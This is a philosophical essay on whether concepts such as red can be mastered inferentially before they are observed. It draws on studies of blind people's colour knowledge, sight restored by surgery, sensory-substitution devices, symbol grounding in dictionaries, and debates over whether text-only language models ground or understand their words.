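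Someone could also have the experience without being able to make the report. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined a woman called Marianna who, like Mary, grew up without seeing colours. Before she goes outside, she spends time in a room with patches of colour on the walls, but no tomatoes, no sky and nobody to tell her the names of the colours. She sees a red patch and can remember afterwards how it looked. But if a friend asks her which patch was red, she may well pick the blue one.

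## What do people who grew up without a sense show?

Marianna could see red but didn't know which colour it was. John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) describes a man with the opposite problem. He was blind and had long puzzled over colour words, with the help of books and friends. One day he boasted that he now knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

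Locke thought that we can get a simple idea like scarlet only through the senses, not from a definition. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes his similar example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow but thinks "yellow" refers to how they feel to the touch.

The friend asked what scarlet is like, and the man could answer that badly but still reason well with the word. Locke doesn't tell us whether he knew that a scarlet coat is red, that it can't also be green all over, or that he would need a sighted person to check. Psychologists have since asked people born blind questions more like these. They are the closest real counterparts to Ruth before her training.

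### Colour words without colours

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tipped their faces upwards. For Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands, but she understood that other people look with their eyes. Kim and colleagues report that by age four she knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only by sight. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

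Kelli was only one child, but blind adults also know how colours relate to one another. According to The American Scholar, Gloria Marmor gave participants 36 cards in 1978, each with a pair of colour words on it, enough for every pairing of nine colours. Similarity judgments about such pairs can be turned into a map that places similar colours close together. For sighted people the map is roughly a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, says that blind people also know that colours form a circle, and that red is closer to orange than to green.

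In a similar comparison that included colour-blind people, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) asked participants to judge the similarity of colours from coloured patches or from names alone. People with red-green colour blindness placed red and green close together when they judged the patches. When they judged only the names, they placed the two further apart, and their judgments formed the usual colour circle. They had learned how "red" and "green" are related without being able to respond differently to the colours themselves. Totally blind participants could judge only the names. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites Shepard and Cooper's results among the evidence that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar.

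*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers whether each blind person privately translates colours into sounds or textures, as Locke's man did, and describes a relevant brain-imaging experiment. Blind and sighted people judged the similarity of colour words in a scanner. In sighted participants, activity in a part of the visual cortex that processes colour reflected how similar the colours were. In blind participants, activity in language-related areas of the upper temporal lobe reflected this similarity instead. This suggests that blind people rely on what they have learned through words, but areas that process sound are close by, so the result doesn't completely rule out that they translate colours into sounds.

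### Knowing how colour works without knowing the colours

If blind people learn what things look like from sighted people's descriptions, the two groups should agree most about whatever is easiest to describe. Kim, Elli and Bedny tested this prediction by giving 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. To measure how easy each feature was to describe, the researchers compared the words sighted participants used for their piles. The score is roughly the chance that two of those words, picked at random, would be the same.

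| Feature | Ease of description (0 to 1) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The result was the opposite of what the description theory predicts. Colour was the easiest feature to describe, but the groups agreed about it least. Sighted participants consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and flamingos and pigs in a pink one. The blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

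Kim and colleagues think blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they have red breasts. Many of the mistakes blind participants made fit this explanation. For example, half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, which would be a reasonable guess about most land mammals. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

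This reasoning sometimes led blind participants to more accurate answers than sight would have. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. Among blind participants, 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20 per cent of sighted participants.

Two years later, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*) separated knowledge of particular colours from an understanding of how colour works. They first asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people for the usual colours of objects such as strawberries, stop signs and books. Practically all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

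The researchers then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Here the groups gave similar answers. They expected two strawberries to match because strawberries are natural objects, and two stop signs to match because their colour has a purpose, but they didn't expect two books to match.

Participants might have remembered hearing about the colours of strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers also invented an island full of unfamiliar things. These included green gems called Enlies, which the islanders used for power, and yellow household sprayers called Kanpas. After hearing about one example, participants judged whether the next would be the same colour. With real objects, the blind group had distinguished natural things from man-made ones a little less sharply than the sighted group, but with the invented objects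 the researchers detected no such difference. Nobody could have told the blind participants about Kanpas, so they were applying general ideas about why things have the colours they do.

Hauptman and colleagues found something similar when they asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. On average, a blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. When explaining their answers about fairy-tale books, one sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. A text-only version of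 GPT-4 gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.5 with those of each group, so language alone seems to contain some of this information.

In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, who worked on all three of these studies, concludes that conversation teaches people how colour works better than it teaches arbitrary facts about colours. Locke held nearly the opposite view, that a blind person could learn the facts about colour but would not understand it.

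These results support Brandom's idea that someone can learn much of a concept's inferential role without using it to observe. But most of the knowledge that blind and sighted participants share applies equally to every colour. If a blind participant had learned "red" and "green" the wrong way round, she could still give perfect answers about Enlies and Kanpas. Her mistake would show in her answers about facts such as the colours of blood and grass, which blind people are less likely to share with sighted people.

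The difference shouldn't be exaggerated. Hauptman and colleagues point out that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow. Blind people also seem better informed about food than about animals. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort the foods into groups. They knew that bananas and lemons are both yellow, but this gave them little reason to group the two together.

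### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish lawyer and natural philosopher, wrote to Locke about a man who was born blind and had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell by looking alone which was which? Molyneux thought not, and Locke agreed.

*Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on the standard reading, the man must recognise the shapes at once, without inference and without having had a chance to learn how they look. Brandom is also interested in recognition without inference, but he allows as much training as the learner needs, so his claim would survive if the man failed at first. The man also differs importantly from Ruth because he can already observe that something is a cube by feeling it, so he is extending an observational concept to another sense.

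In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported the best-known attempt to answer Molyneux's question. They tested five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind since birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas. Project Prakash, which finds and treats children with curable blindness, had arranged their surgery. Before the surgery, they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes.

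Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, the patients did matching tasks with large toy blocks. They examined one block and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time using only touch and 92 per cent using only sight. But when they felt the first block and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

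The researchers could retest only three of them, one after five days, one after a week and one after about twenty weeks. All three had improved without training, even though the blocks were new. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* gives their later scores as about 80 per cent.

The first scores may not answer Molyneux's question. Schwenkler (2012) argues that the patients may not yet have been able to see the blocks as solid shapes that stay the same from different angles. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they could have passed the purely visual task by comparing simpler features, such as the number of lines. If so, they may have had trouble seeing the shapes at all, rather than connecting sight to touch. Held and colleagues had already argued that the patients improved too quickly for this to be the explanation, because newly sighted people usually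 take many months to learn to pick out objects.

Brandom's claim doesn't depend on which account is right, because under either one the patients lacked a visual response to shapes they knew by touch and quickly acquired one. The experiment is still only indirect evidence for his claim, because matching a block isn't the same as reporting its shape. A child could also have passed by reasoning that the block she felt had a notch and that only one of the blocks in front of her did.

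Later studies suggest that the time people need varies widely. The 2023 paper *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* notes later work in which knowledge transferred from touch to sight more quickly. Within months, other treated children learned to combine sight and touch to judge size about as precisely as is mathematically possible. But Huber (2015) reports that adults who recover their sight often find the visual world confusing many months after surgery.

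Even some loose associations between words and shapes seem to take time to develop. Sighted people tend to match "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, also from 2023, did not find this tendency in blind people, or in patients in the first few months after cataract surgery.

### Naming colours after surgery

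In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described removing the cataracts of a thirteen-year-old boy who had been born blind or had lost his sight too early to remember seeing. After the operation the boy kept forgetting which of two animals was the cat and which was the dog, and he was ashamed to ask. One day he caught the cat, which he knew by touch, looked at her steadily, and told her that he would know her another time. He was using a response he already had, to touch, to teach himself a visual one. Colour would be a better test of Brandom's claim than shape, because nobody can recognise red by touch.

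Before the operation, the boy could tell black, white and scarlet apart in strong light, as many people with cataracts can. Afterwards he didn't recognise these colours or think they were the ones he had known by those names. He seems to have been wrong about this, by the test of whether earlier and later claims can conflict. If someone had told him before the operation that a certain coat was scarlet, he would have had no reason to stop believing it afterwards. He had lost the ability to tell scarlet by looking and had to learn it again.

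Another patient found colours easier. The 1843 review in *Medico-Chirurgical Transactions. Vol. XXV* describes a patient of a Mr Ware who could distinguish only colours before surgery. On the third or fourth day after the operation, the patient could point out several things by name and colour.

Both patients had responded to colours before, so neither had a purely theoretical concept of them. A cleaner test would begin with someone who could tell only light from dark. Researchers would record what she knew about colours before surgery, then show her coloured patches over the following weeks and ask her to name them. There seems to be no modern study of this kind. Such a study would also have to include some patients who got no help with colour names, to show how much the others learned from being corrected.

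### Hearing red

The EyeMusic, a program that turns pictures into sound for blind people, is a real counterpart to Ruth's humming glasses. It sweeps across a picture from left to right, using higher notes for things higher up and a different instrument for each colour. In some versions brass instruments stand for blue, so a user who heard a trumpet and said "scarlet" would be wrong.

A woman born blind who learns to respond to red through hearing is probably the closest human match to the conversion Brandom describes. She may have talked about red for thirty years without ever picking out a red thing, and she learns the new responses through a sense she already has. By contrast, sight-restoring surgery gives a patient new experiences and new responses together, and chick sexers could already recognize a rooster by sight.

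In *A number-form area in the blind*, nine blind people spent 25 to 30 hours learning to recognise simple shapes and their colours with the EyeMusic. Then, in a brain scanner, they heard the shapes I, V and X in blue, red or white. Before each trial they were told whether to identify the colour, the Latin letter or the Roman numeral, so the right answer to the same sound could be "red", "V" or "five". Like the physicist and the technician watching one hooked trail, they could respond to one event with different concepts, which have different consequences. Someone who hears a V as the number five can add it to another number, but she can't do that with red.

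Other people have learned to use the device for harder tasks:

- *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound* tested 13 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people on fine detail, after a training session that lasted 22 minutes on average. Most of the blind participants had practised with the EyeMusic before, but three had not. One more blind person went through the training but couldn't do the task.
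- *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution* involved 12 people who had already had 50 to 70 hours of practice with such devices. They learned to identify the shapes of faces by sound, and could use some of what they had learned on new faces.

Blind people can also learn to perceive objects at a distance through touch. In the 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair. Blind people who sat in the chair and controlled the camera themselves came to perceive objects as being in front of them rather than on their backs. Once, when somebody zoomed the lens without warning, the person in the chair threw up his arms and lurched backwards, as if something were coming at his face. It seems unlikely that he first noticed a pattern spreading across his back and then inferred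 what it meant. But this is one anecdote, and a person might avoid an object without being able to report what it is.

The EyeMusic studies leave the same question open about colour. After 25 hours of practice, a user might still recognise the instrument, recall that it means red, and infer that the shape is red. Or she might say "red" directly, as Ruth eventually did with her glasses. She could get every answer right either way, so accuracy can't show which she is doing.

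Neil Harbisson, an artist who has seen only in shades of grey since birth, says he went from the first stage to the second. Since the early 2000s he has used a camera that turns the colour in front of it into a musical note. He says he had to memorise the notes and the colour names at first, but after a while no longer had to think about the notes. The process he describes closely resembles the physicist's training, and Harbisson, like Ruth, can see the things whose colours he is naming. But the only evidence is his own account of his thinking.

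Experimenters could test this by timing users as they named either the colour or the instrument. A user who infers the colour from the instrument should take longer to name the colour than the instrument, at least early in training. If she has come to report colours directly, she might name the colour first and have to stop to think about the instrument. Experimenters could also give her a second task, such as counting backwards, which should interfere more with reasoning than with a direct response.

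The most revealing test would adapt the rigged cloud chamber. After the user had practiced for months, the researchers would swap the instrument for red with the one for blue and tell her about the swap. A user who reasoned from the instrument could replace one premise and make few mistakes, but one who responded directly should make many until she had retrained.

Everyone in these studies learned to make new observations with the help of ones they could already make. Cheselden's boy could feel the cat, the patients in India could feel the blocks, and EyeMusic users can hear which instrument is playing and whether a teacher says they got the colour right. The blind participants in the colour studies had also spent their lives touching bananas and hearing people talk about them. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, grasped what words were for when her teacher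 spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other.

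## Could a whole system of concepts begin without any observation?

Brandom denies global independence, on which a speaker could have all her concepts without any of the responses that let her observe. In his terms, purely theoretical concepts do not form an autonomous language game, a practice of using language that people could take part in without taking part in any other. He accepts local independence, on which a speaker can have a particular concept without the response that would let her observe with it, or the response without the concept. Helen Keller could feel water before she had a word for it, and Ruth could report heat and barking before she could report red.

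Similarly, any guest at a party can arrive after somebody else, but they can't all do so. Brandom has to explain why any concept can likewise begin without observation, but not all of them can.

### The argument from conversation

Brandom gives his argument in two sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To talk at all, a person must give and ask for reasons, so she must respond to what other people say.
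2. A parrot can respond to noises. A speaker must take an utterance as a claim, for example by taking her friend to have said that his door is red.
3. To take an utterance in this way is to apply a concept to it.
4. She can't always do this by inference. If she works out what her friend said from the sounds he made, she must first recognise the sounds, and if she infers those too, she needs yet another premise.
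5. So she applies some concepts to utterances without inference.
6. Concepts that she can apply without inference are observational, so anyone who talks has some observational concepts.

This fits Brandom's view that we can hear what people mean as well as the sounds they make. But responding to an utterance may not involve applying a concept to it. If a friend says "The scarf is scarlet" and Ruth answers "Then it's red," she has applied the concept red to the scarf, and she need not have thought about his utterance at all. Brandom describes learning such moves as learning to respond reliably to utterances with other utterances.

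He could answer that a speaker also has to keep track of who is committed to what. If another friend says the scarf is green, Ruth has to notice that her friends disagree before she can ask either of them for a reason. She needs the concept of somebody saying something to notice this. This answer seems right, and it is enough for the argument.

### Observing words and observing the world

But the argument shows only that a speaker needs some observational concepts, and concepts of utterances would be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a man called Izzy who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Izzy can tell without inference that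 somebody has asked him a question. He therefore has the observational concepts that Brandom's argument requires, although he has never seen, heard or touched most of what the messages are about.

Suppose everyone were in Izzy's position. A colony of people in chambers has exchanged messages for generations, with nobody outside. They can report who wrote what, and argue about it. They have a word "red" that entails "coloured" and excludes "green". The argument from conversation doesn't rule out that they can talk, but it is hard to see what would make their word about a colour and not just a piece in an elaborate game.

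Brandom would probably reject the colony's "red", because he also says that moves between claims are empty without moves from the world into language. He may be right, but the argument from conversation doesn't establish it. The colonists do have moves into language, and all of them start from messages.

Brandom allows one exception, a region of language that involves no observation because none of its concepts are inferentially connected, directly or indirectly, to an observational concept. He suggests that pure mathematics may be insulated in this way, even though people apply it to things they can see. If Ruth has seven scarves in one drawer and five in another and infers that she has twelve, Brandom says she is using arithmetic to guide an inference about scarves, which is different from inferring the presence of a muon from its trail. But mathematicians still have to recognise what other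 mathematicians have written, so nobody could speak only the language of mathematics.

### Is reading a kind of observation?

If a user types "My scarf is scarlet" into a chatbot, it may answer "So it's red." If he then asks what he said about his scarf, the chatbot can tell him that he called it scarlet. His words seem to prompt this answer directly, as the traffic light prompts the driver to say "It's red." A text-only model can therefore meet the requirement to recognise utterances, if it makes claims at all, which is a separate question.

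Whether receiving text counts as sensing depends on the definition. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, distinguishes three things people may mean by sensing: input from outside, rich sensory experience, and analog or picture-like representation. Text is input from outside, but it reaches a language model as a series of numbered tokens, which are not picture-like, and it is far from clear that the model experiences anything.

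It is harder to say whether text connects a model to the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it does not. They imagined two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller think that however good its predictions become, the octopus cannot learn what "coconut" means, because it has no access to coconuts.

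Gomes and Shyam reply that people have spent centuries writing down what they found out, so the text depends on how the world is. They also draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who counts any knowledge used to reach further knowledge as evidence. Newton used Kepler's laws as evidence, although Kepler had inferred them from Tycho Brahe's observations. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5°C but not the experience from which he learned it. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from our access to quarks, which nobody perceives directly either.

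Unlike the octopus, which has only signals, physicists can see their instruments and can connect "quark" to their many other observational concepts. Bird's examples also concern how someone becomes entitled to a belief that he already understands. Newton knew what "planet" meant when he read Kepler, whereas Bender and Koller deny that the octopus understands the messages at all.

Brandom holds that the physicist reports the muon, and not its trail, because of the inferential role of the word she uses. This raises the further problem of why a model isn't observing the rain when it reads "It is raining in Oslo" and repeats it. The rain caused a witness to write the sentence, and the sentence caused the model's output.

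The best answer seems to be that one link in this chain is somebody's claim. If anyone doubts a reader who repeats the sentence, the reader can refer them to the witness, who is answerable for it, whereas with a vapour trail there is no one to ask for reasons. So a reader can observe what people have written, but learns about the rain only through their testimony, as Ruth first learned the colour of her friend's door.

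### Words that lead only to more words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that nobody could learn a first language from words alone. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Every entry she looks up leads her only to more characters. The symbol grounding problem is Harnad's name for the difficulty of giving such symbols meaning.

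According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. The learner would form sensory representations of things and pick out the features that distinguish one category from another. She could then learn other words by combining those she already had. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and has been told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra she sees.

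In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) calculated how small the basic set could be. They treated a dictionary as a graph in which each word is a point, with an arrow to every word whose definition uses it. Someone can learn a word from the dictionary once she knows all the words in its definition. A grounding set is a set of words that would let her learn all the rest in this way.

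To see how this works, consider a dictionary with only five words:

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| scarlet | red, colour |
| red | colour, blood |
| colour | red |
| blood | red, wound |
| wound | blood |

No definition uses "scarlet", so knowing it wouldn't help anyone learn the other words. A learner who knows only "red" can learn "colour", but then she is stuck, because "blood" requires "wound" and "wound" requires "blood". She needs to know at least one word in each of the three loops, which are red–colour, red–blood and blood–wound. No single word is in all three, but two words are enough. She could start with "red" and "blood", "red" and "wound", or "blood" and "colour". If she starts with "blood" and "colour", she can learn from the dictionary that red is the colour of blood, and then learn the other words.

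Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues did the same with four real dictionaries. They kept removing words that appeared in no remaining definition until there were none left to remove, and called the rest the Kernel. Then they searched the Kernel for the smallest grounding set, a problem that no known method solves quickly for every graph. With optimisation software, they found exact answers for the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries. After several days of computing, their answers for Webster and WordNet were only close to the smallest possible.

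| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries were meant to define everything with about 2,000 simple words. Their editors didn't keep to the list, but in principle fewer than a quarter of that number would have been enough.

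These numbers are rough because the researchers used only the most common meaning of each word, left out words such as "if", and treated each definition as an unordered list of words. A learner who connected "kennel" with "dog" and "house" would count as knowing what a kennel is, even if she thought it was a dog that lived in a house.

It is also unclear which words most need a connection to the senses. Most of the Kernel is a Core, in which a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. The rest consists of small clusters called Satellites, and every smallest grounding set contains words from both. In the 2014 analysis the Satellites were more concrete than the Core, but *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), by much the same group, described them as less concrete.

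The graph exactly parallels Brandom's distinction. As long as no word appears in its own definition, a learner can leave any one word until she knows all the others, but she can't do this for every word. In a finite dictionary where every word has a definition, tracing definitions back must eventually lead to a word already visited. So there is always at least one loop, and the learner must know some word in it before she starts.

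This doesn't show that she must learn that word through her senses, though Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume she must. An inferentialist could say that the words in a loop help give one another their content. Also, rather than looking up words one at a time, a language model learns them from billions of examples of how people use them together. The dictionary figures don't measure how much a model can learn this way. Whether relations among words could settle what the words are about is a further question.

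What someone learns from a definition also depends on how she knows the words in it. Before her training, Ruth knew blood by touch and by what people said about it. She could learn that red is the colour of blood and still be unable to pick out a red scarf. Someone who had often seen blood but never come across the word "red" could read the same definition and pick out the scarf straight away.

### A thinker without senses

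Chalmers argues that a being could think even if it had never been able to sense anything. His "pure thinker" has no sight, hearing or touch, no feeling of its own body, and no mental images. He doubts that any human has ever been like this. But we can conceive of an artificial system that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

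Chalmers considers several such reasons. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that every concept is partly made up of sensory experience or representation. He finds this plausible for the concept of red but not for the concept of two. Others hold that what people think depends on their surroundings. For example, thoughts about water depend on what is in the lakes and rivers. He accepts this for water but sees no reason to extend it to a solitary thinker adding two and two.

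A pure thinker would not be limited to arithmetic. Chalmers thinks it could have concepts of itself, of thinking, and of cause, law and truth. It could suppose that something outside it causes its thoughts. But it could not fully grasp certain other concepts:

- It could have at most a partial grasp of sensory concepts such as red, loud and painful.
- It could not fully grasp bodily actions such as walking and dancing, since it has never performed them or felt them.
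- It might understand space mathematically without having the concept of space that people get from perception.
- It could not think of anything in its surroundings as "this" or "that".
- It probably could not think about Barack Obama or water as such, though it might think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics".

Chalmers then imagines giving this being language, through an input that involves no seeing or hearing. After receiving enough sentences about Obama, it could think about him, as people can think about politicians they have only read about. It could use "red" knowledgeably in conversation, but would understand it only as Mary does in her black-and-white room. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses is not enough to show that they can't think, though he does not claim that they do.

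Brandom could accept the being with language, which responds to what other people tell it, but not the silent one. On his account, grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word, and nobody is there to hold a solitary thinker to what it has said. This would be a reason to deny that pure thinkers are possible, one that Chalmers does not discuss, and it ties thought to conversation rather than to the senses. Someone who thinks a solitary being could obviously prove a theorem will instead take this as a reason to reject Brandom's account. Imagining the case can't settle the matter, because Brandom would deny that we are imagining a proof.

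### Referring to things through other people

Many people know only that elms and beeches are trees and can't tell one from the other. If one of these people points to an elm and says "That's a beech," he has said something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this example to argue that a speaker doesn't need to be able to identify what his words refer to. The word refers to beeches because its history of use leads back to them and the speaker relies on people who can tell the trees apart.

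Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke is different because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

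A language model trained on the same sentence also got the name from those people. Critics often say that a model receives only the forms of words, and that forms alone can't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have histories, which can connect them to things even if the model has no access to those histories.

This works only if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think it may, but they don't claim to have shown that it does. Perhaps a speaker must also intend to use a word as other people use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that small children refer to things without thinking explicitly about their linguistic community, so any such intention must be very undemanding. They leave open whether a model could have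 it.

Even if a model's words refer, the model may not have the corresponding concepts. A sentence about Peano in a library book refers to Peano, and so does a photocopy of it, but neither the book nor the photocopier has a concept of him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. Brandom's claim about conversion requires more than reference, because a speaker can start using a concept in observation only if she has already mastered its use in inference.

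Reference through other people does explain how Izzy differs from the colonists. The people who write to him have seen red things, so his "red" has a history that leads back to a colour, while the colonists' word has no such history. Izzy is joining a language that other people already use to report what they observe. A text-only model is doing the same, if it is joining a language at all. Brandom denies that a whole language could begin without observation, but this doesn't rule out someone joining an existing language after observing only words, and then acquiring a first response to red.

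### What would connect a model's internal states to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider a model's internal states as well as its words. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for a representation's connection to any of five things: something in the world, sensory representations, other words, what the other person in a conversation means, or a store of facts. They argue that only a connection to the world can solve Harnad's problem, because the others connect representations only to more representations.

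They make this objection to Harnad's own solution. If a learner connects the word "horse" to a sensory representation of horses, we still have to explain what makes that representation about horses. To illustrate, they imagine a "sensorigraph", an implant that records everything its wearer senses and does throughout life. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would connect "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of how other beings had dealt with the world.

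Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a representation needs two kinds of relation to what it represents. First, it must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. This isn't enough, because smoke can't be mistaken. Second, it must have a history that gives it a function. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so detecting edges is their function, and firing when there is no edge is an error. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* also sets two conditions, taken from theories that explain representation by function.

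Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can have such a history, especially when developers fine-tune them on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters mark down "Raspberries are blue," training favours internal states that help the model get the colour of raspberries right. Those states might then have the function of representing what raspberries are like, even though the model has never received a picture of one. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model could have such states without understanding anything.

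Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that a connection to the world is what matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Ratings do leave room for doubt, because raters reward what they believe, so training will favour any mistake they all share. It is therefore hard to say whether the function of these states is to track raspberries or people's opinions about raspberries. A chick sexer whose teachers all made the same mistake would learn to make it too, but she could discover it by cutting a chick open, whereas a text-only model would have to rely on somebody else to look.

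## Does a model trained on text master the inferential use of its words?

Before her training, Ruth also relied on other people to look at things for her, but she reasoned about red without fault. Brandom's claim about adding responses concerns someone in her position, so it applies to a language model only if the model already has the inferential half of the concept. One reason to doubt that it does is that a model may not use its words consistently enough to count as having mastered them. Another is that Brandom thinks an utterance is a claim only if people hold the speaker answerable for it, and a model could use "red" perfectly without anyone holding it answerable.

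### What prediction rewards

Suppose a story in the training data reads, "Nina's coat was scarlet and Olga's was green. The only red coat in the hall belonged to Nina." When predicting the last word, a model that has not connected "scarlet" with "red" might give each name a probability of one half. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so here it is 1 bit. A model that gave "Nina" a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of only 0.07 bits. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss, so over billions of sentences it favours internal states that help the model track what a sentence implies and rules out.

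Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, accept part of this, though they deny that models understand anything. They think much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, so the statistics of text reflect some of it. In *Computation and its Connotations*, deontologistics gives an example in which "dog" is a likely continuation of "Beware of the", partly because a dog is the sort of thing one can beware of.

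But a likely continuation need not be a consequence. "Pepper" is very likely to follow "salt and", but buying salt doesn't commit anyone to buying pepper. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), an exposition of a book by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom, explains that premises are a good reason for a conclusion if it would be incoherent to accept all of them and reject it, and it isn't incoherent to buy salt alone. Similarity between words is no better a substitute for consequence. "Red" and "green" turn up in much the same sentences, so a model may give them similar embeddings, yet the claim that a scarf is red excludes the claim that it is green. Similarity is also symmetrical, whereas "scarlet" entails "red" but not the reverse.

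New information can also spoil some good inferences, as it did with John's reports about ties, but not others. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) discusses two of Brandom's examples. A rectangular figure is polygonal whatever else we learn, but a sailor who expects a storm because the morning sky is red may have to reconsider if the barometer is rising. A model could learn even this difference by predicting text, since the people who wrote its training data mostly respected it. To find out whether it has, we have to test whether it uses a word consistently across tasks.

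### Defining a word and using it

Teachers often ask for a definition because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. A pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and her poems wrong. If she gives the right definition, we expect her poems to be right too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this expectation holds for language models. They use the term "potemkin" for cases where a model passes a test that would show understanding in a person, but then misapplies the concept.

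Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts it had defined correctly, each model then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fall under the concept. The models got about 40 per cent wrong on both the generating and the editing tasks. They classified examples wrongly about 27 or 28 per cent of the time. The reported failure rate for classifying is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

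In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme, so it had the knowledge the task required but didn't use it. Although rhyme depends on sound, we can't excuse this mistake the way we would excuse Ruth for picking the wrong scarf.
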